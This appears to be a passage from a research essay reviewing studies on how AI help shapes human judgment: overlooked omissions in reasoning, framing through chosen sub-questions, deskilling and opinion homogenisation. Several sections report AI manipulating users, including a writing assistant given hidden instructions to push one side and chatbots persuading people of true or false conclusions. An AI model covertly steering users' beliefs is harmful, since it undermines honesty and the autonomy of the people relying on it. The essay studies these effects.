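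Missing steps are harder to spot than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one chain of thought about whether something was morally acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those missing an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors. Omissions were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning the researchers examined from six models.

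This study tested chains of thought in general, but the result probably also applies to trees of sub-questions. Ought's film-review judges also overlooked missing evidence, and they had less context than Park and colleagues' participants. People reading AI output in everyday life may find even fewer errors, because nobody asks them to look for any.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a task much closer to checking a table in Elicit. Participants checked answers that an AI system had extracted from documents. They used the full document, a few passages that a search tool had picked out, or another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also fast with the explanations, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were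 long. Someone using Elicit should probably read the quotations before the written reasoning, although a quotation can also mislead when the rest of the paper changes its meaning.

### Choosing the sub-questions

Whoever writes the sub-questions largely decides what the answer will take into account. Suppose a town wants to know whether to close a small library branch that costs $300,000 and gets 25,000 visits a year. Two programs split the question differently, and every sub-answer is correct.

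| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions | What does a visit cost at the branch? What does one cost at the main library? | How many visits are by people who can't get to the main library? Is there anything similar nearby? |
| Answers | $12 and $5 | 15,000, and no |
| Conclusion | Close the branch | Keep it open |

Someone who checked each step of either argument would find nothing wrong, but combining the two is more useful. If the branch closes, 10,000 visits move to the main library at a cost of $50,000, and the other 15,000 stop. The town saves $250,000, or about $17 for every lost visit. It then has to decide whether a visit is worth that much, a question neither program's argument addressed.

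Experiments with doctors suggest that such choices affect even experts. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians planned treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without help, they chose one of the plans on the AI's list 15.6% of the time. When the AI presented those plans as "options to consider", they chose one 38.5% of the time. Good lists raised the figure from 29.7% to 57.2%. Poor lists raised it from 1.8% to 17.8%, so some clinicians chose plans that hardly any of them would have chosen alone.

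A list of options to avoid had less effect overall. But when the AI wrongly advised against a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This is the closest these experiments come to having the AI leave an option out. Clinicians would probably find an omission harder to notice than a warning.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants saw an AI recommendation alongside an alternative. Those who rejected the recommendation were more likely to pick that alternative than people who hadn't seen it. They picked it about as often when the software had chosen it at random as when it had tried to predict the option they would have thought of on their own.

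Opinionated assistants can also influence what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got suggested sentences from text-davinci-002, the model in Ought's case studies. The researchers had given the model hidden instructions to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to express the same opinion in a later survey.

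The researchers deliberately made the assistant very one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have fixed views. But *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, reports similar shifts in two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. If so, the effect may be weaker for someone who only reads a tree of sub-questions, and stronger for someone who edits a model's suggested questions and thinks of them as their own.

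Chatbots can bias readers without anyone intending it. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that accurate chatbot summaries of historical events also shifted readers' opinions. Conservative framing, however, mainly moved people who already leaned conservative, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

AI can also broaden what people consider. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), participants facing a personal decision saw AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system added a third option to their original list, they became more than seven times as likely to consider something outside that list. This could greatly help someone who has overlooked a good option. But the sepsis experiment shows that people also take up bad options once an AI lists them, so a longer list helps only if the added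 options are good.

### Arguing for true and false conclusions

In these experiments on framing, people often didn't know that anyone was trying to influence them, but a model can also argue openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared general-purpose chatbots with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In most of the conversations, people discussed a British policy proposal for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after.

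Ordinary members of the public moved people's ratings by 4.7 points on average, compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved them by about 13 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After that they moved ratings by 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

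The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of *accurate* claims.

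Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, even if they do nothing but check them. They have to judge the argument by how well supported it looks, and a model can make both true and false conclusions look well supported. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt the other side had made things up. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) calls this persuasive ability "fundamentally dual-use", meaning that a model that can talk people out of false beliefs can also mislead them when instructed to.

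Persuasion also affected what people did with real money. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the comparison group did, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

But most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Participants were also paid to have these conversations, which many people would otherwise ignore. Hackenburg and colleagues add that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so people who talked to those models might have ended up better informed.

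A research assistant is not instructed to win an argument, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary use of Elicit. It is more relevant to debate and factored evaluation, where an expert tries to get a judge to accept an answer. Ought's limits on message length may have helped protect its judges, since a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. However, such limits also restrict the honest side, as they did in the film-review experiment.

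### Effort and skill

In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking*, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when AI helped them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such answers describe people's experience and don't show that they have lost any skill. Someone who puts less thought into a routine report may still be able to think hard when it matters.

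Observations of people at work provide somewhat better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season could also explain the difference.

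Randomised experiments can rule out such explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The control group never had AI. The table shows results for those three problems. "Skipped" means that someone moved on without a real attempt, which the researchers treated as giving up.

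| Task | People included | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without help. The loss shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

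The control group also got more practice, because its members had to solve every problem themselves. The AI may therefore have deprived people of practice without damaging any ability they already had. The tests came right after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

People's results seemed to depend on how they used the AI. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or clarification may have been more motivated.

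*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. They may have asked for help because they found the puzzles harder, so the AI help may not have caused the difference.

The evidence that the kind of help matters is stronger. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help harmed high-school students' later performance in mathematics, while a version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people studied mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly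 more than the group without hints, but the difference between the two hint groups wasn't significant.

Whether splitting a question harms the user's own reasoning could depend on who answers the sub-questions. If the program suggests them and the user answers, they are much like a tutor's hints. If the program answers them too, the user gets even less practice than someone who has to think of follow-up questions for a chatbot. In both cases, the user gets no practice in dividing a problem. These trials tested short exercises, so they show little about the effects of spending years forecasting or making policy with such a program.

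### When everyone asks the same model

Help from a model can harm a group even if it benefits every member. Asking several advisers doesn't correct an error they all share, just as voting among workers doesn't. If five advisers repeat what the same model told them, their agreement will only make the answer look more certain than it is.

There is reasonable evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which AI help improved people's creative writing, especially that of less creative writers, but made the results more similar. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that AI agents choosing on people's behalf made less distinctive and less varied choices than people made themselves.

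However, similar wording doesn't have to mean similar thinking. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, measured the similarity of programs submitted to the same contest on Kaggle, a data-science website. The code had become more alike in its wording, but he found no sign that contestants were solving the problems in more similar ways. This is the best reply to the worry about sameness, because AI assistants spread early in programming. But contestants have a strong incentive to find an approach that others have missed, and someone looking up a policy question usually doesn't.

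People can also pick up a model's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about 33% of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. If many people used the same system, they would tend to become biased in the same direction.

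These studies used writing tools, agents and a simple classifier. A tree of sub-questions wouldn't make its users' answers more independent if copies of one model wrote and answered all the sub-questions. Using different models for different branches might help, but only as far as those models make different mistakes.

### Answering first and seeing the other side

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't seem to be enough to protect their judgment. Participants in the faces experiment answered first on every trial, and the AI still influenced them. Answering first is one of a group of techniques called cognitive forcing, which make people think before taking advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which these techniques reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people became warier of the AI without getting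 better at telling when it was wrong.

Having people answer first may work better if they then learn why their answer was worse. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* describes a version in which people made a choice before seeing an explanation that compared two options. Over time, their initial choices moved closer to an expert's. As mentioned above, the drawback is that people are drawn to whatever alternative the explanation presents.

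Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

Counter-evidence helps people who look at it. In the Theta experiment, 45 participants wrote that they rejected an answer because the linked sources contradicted it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

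Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Those who did took about two minutes per question, compared with about one minute for those who didn't. At about one extra minute per fact, opening the sources for 500 extracted facts would add more than eight hours to a literature review.
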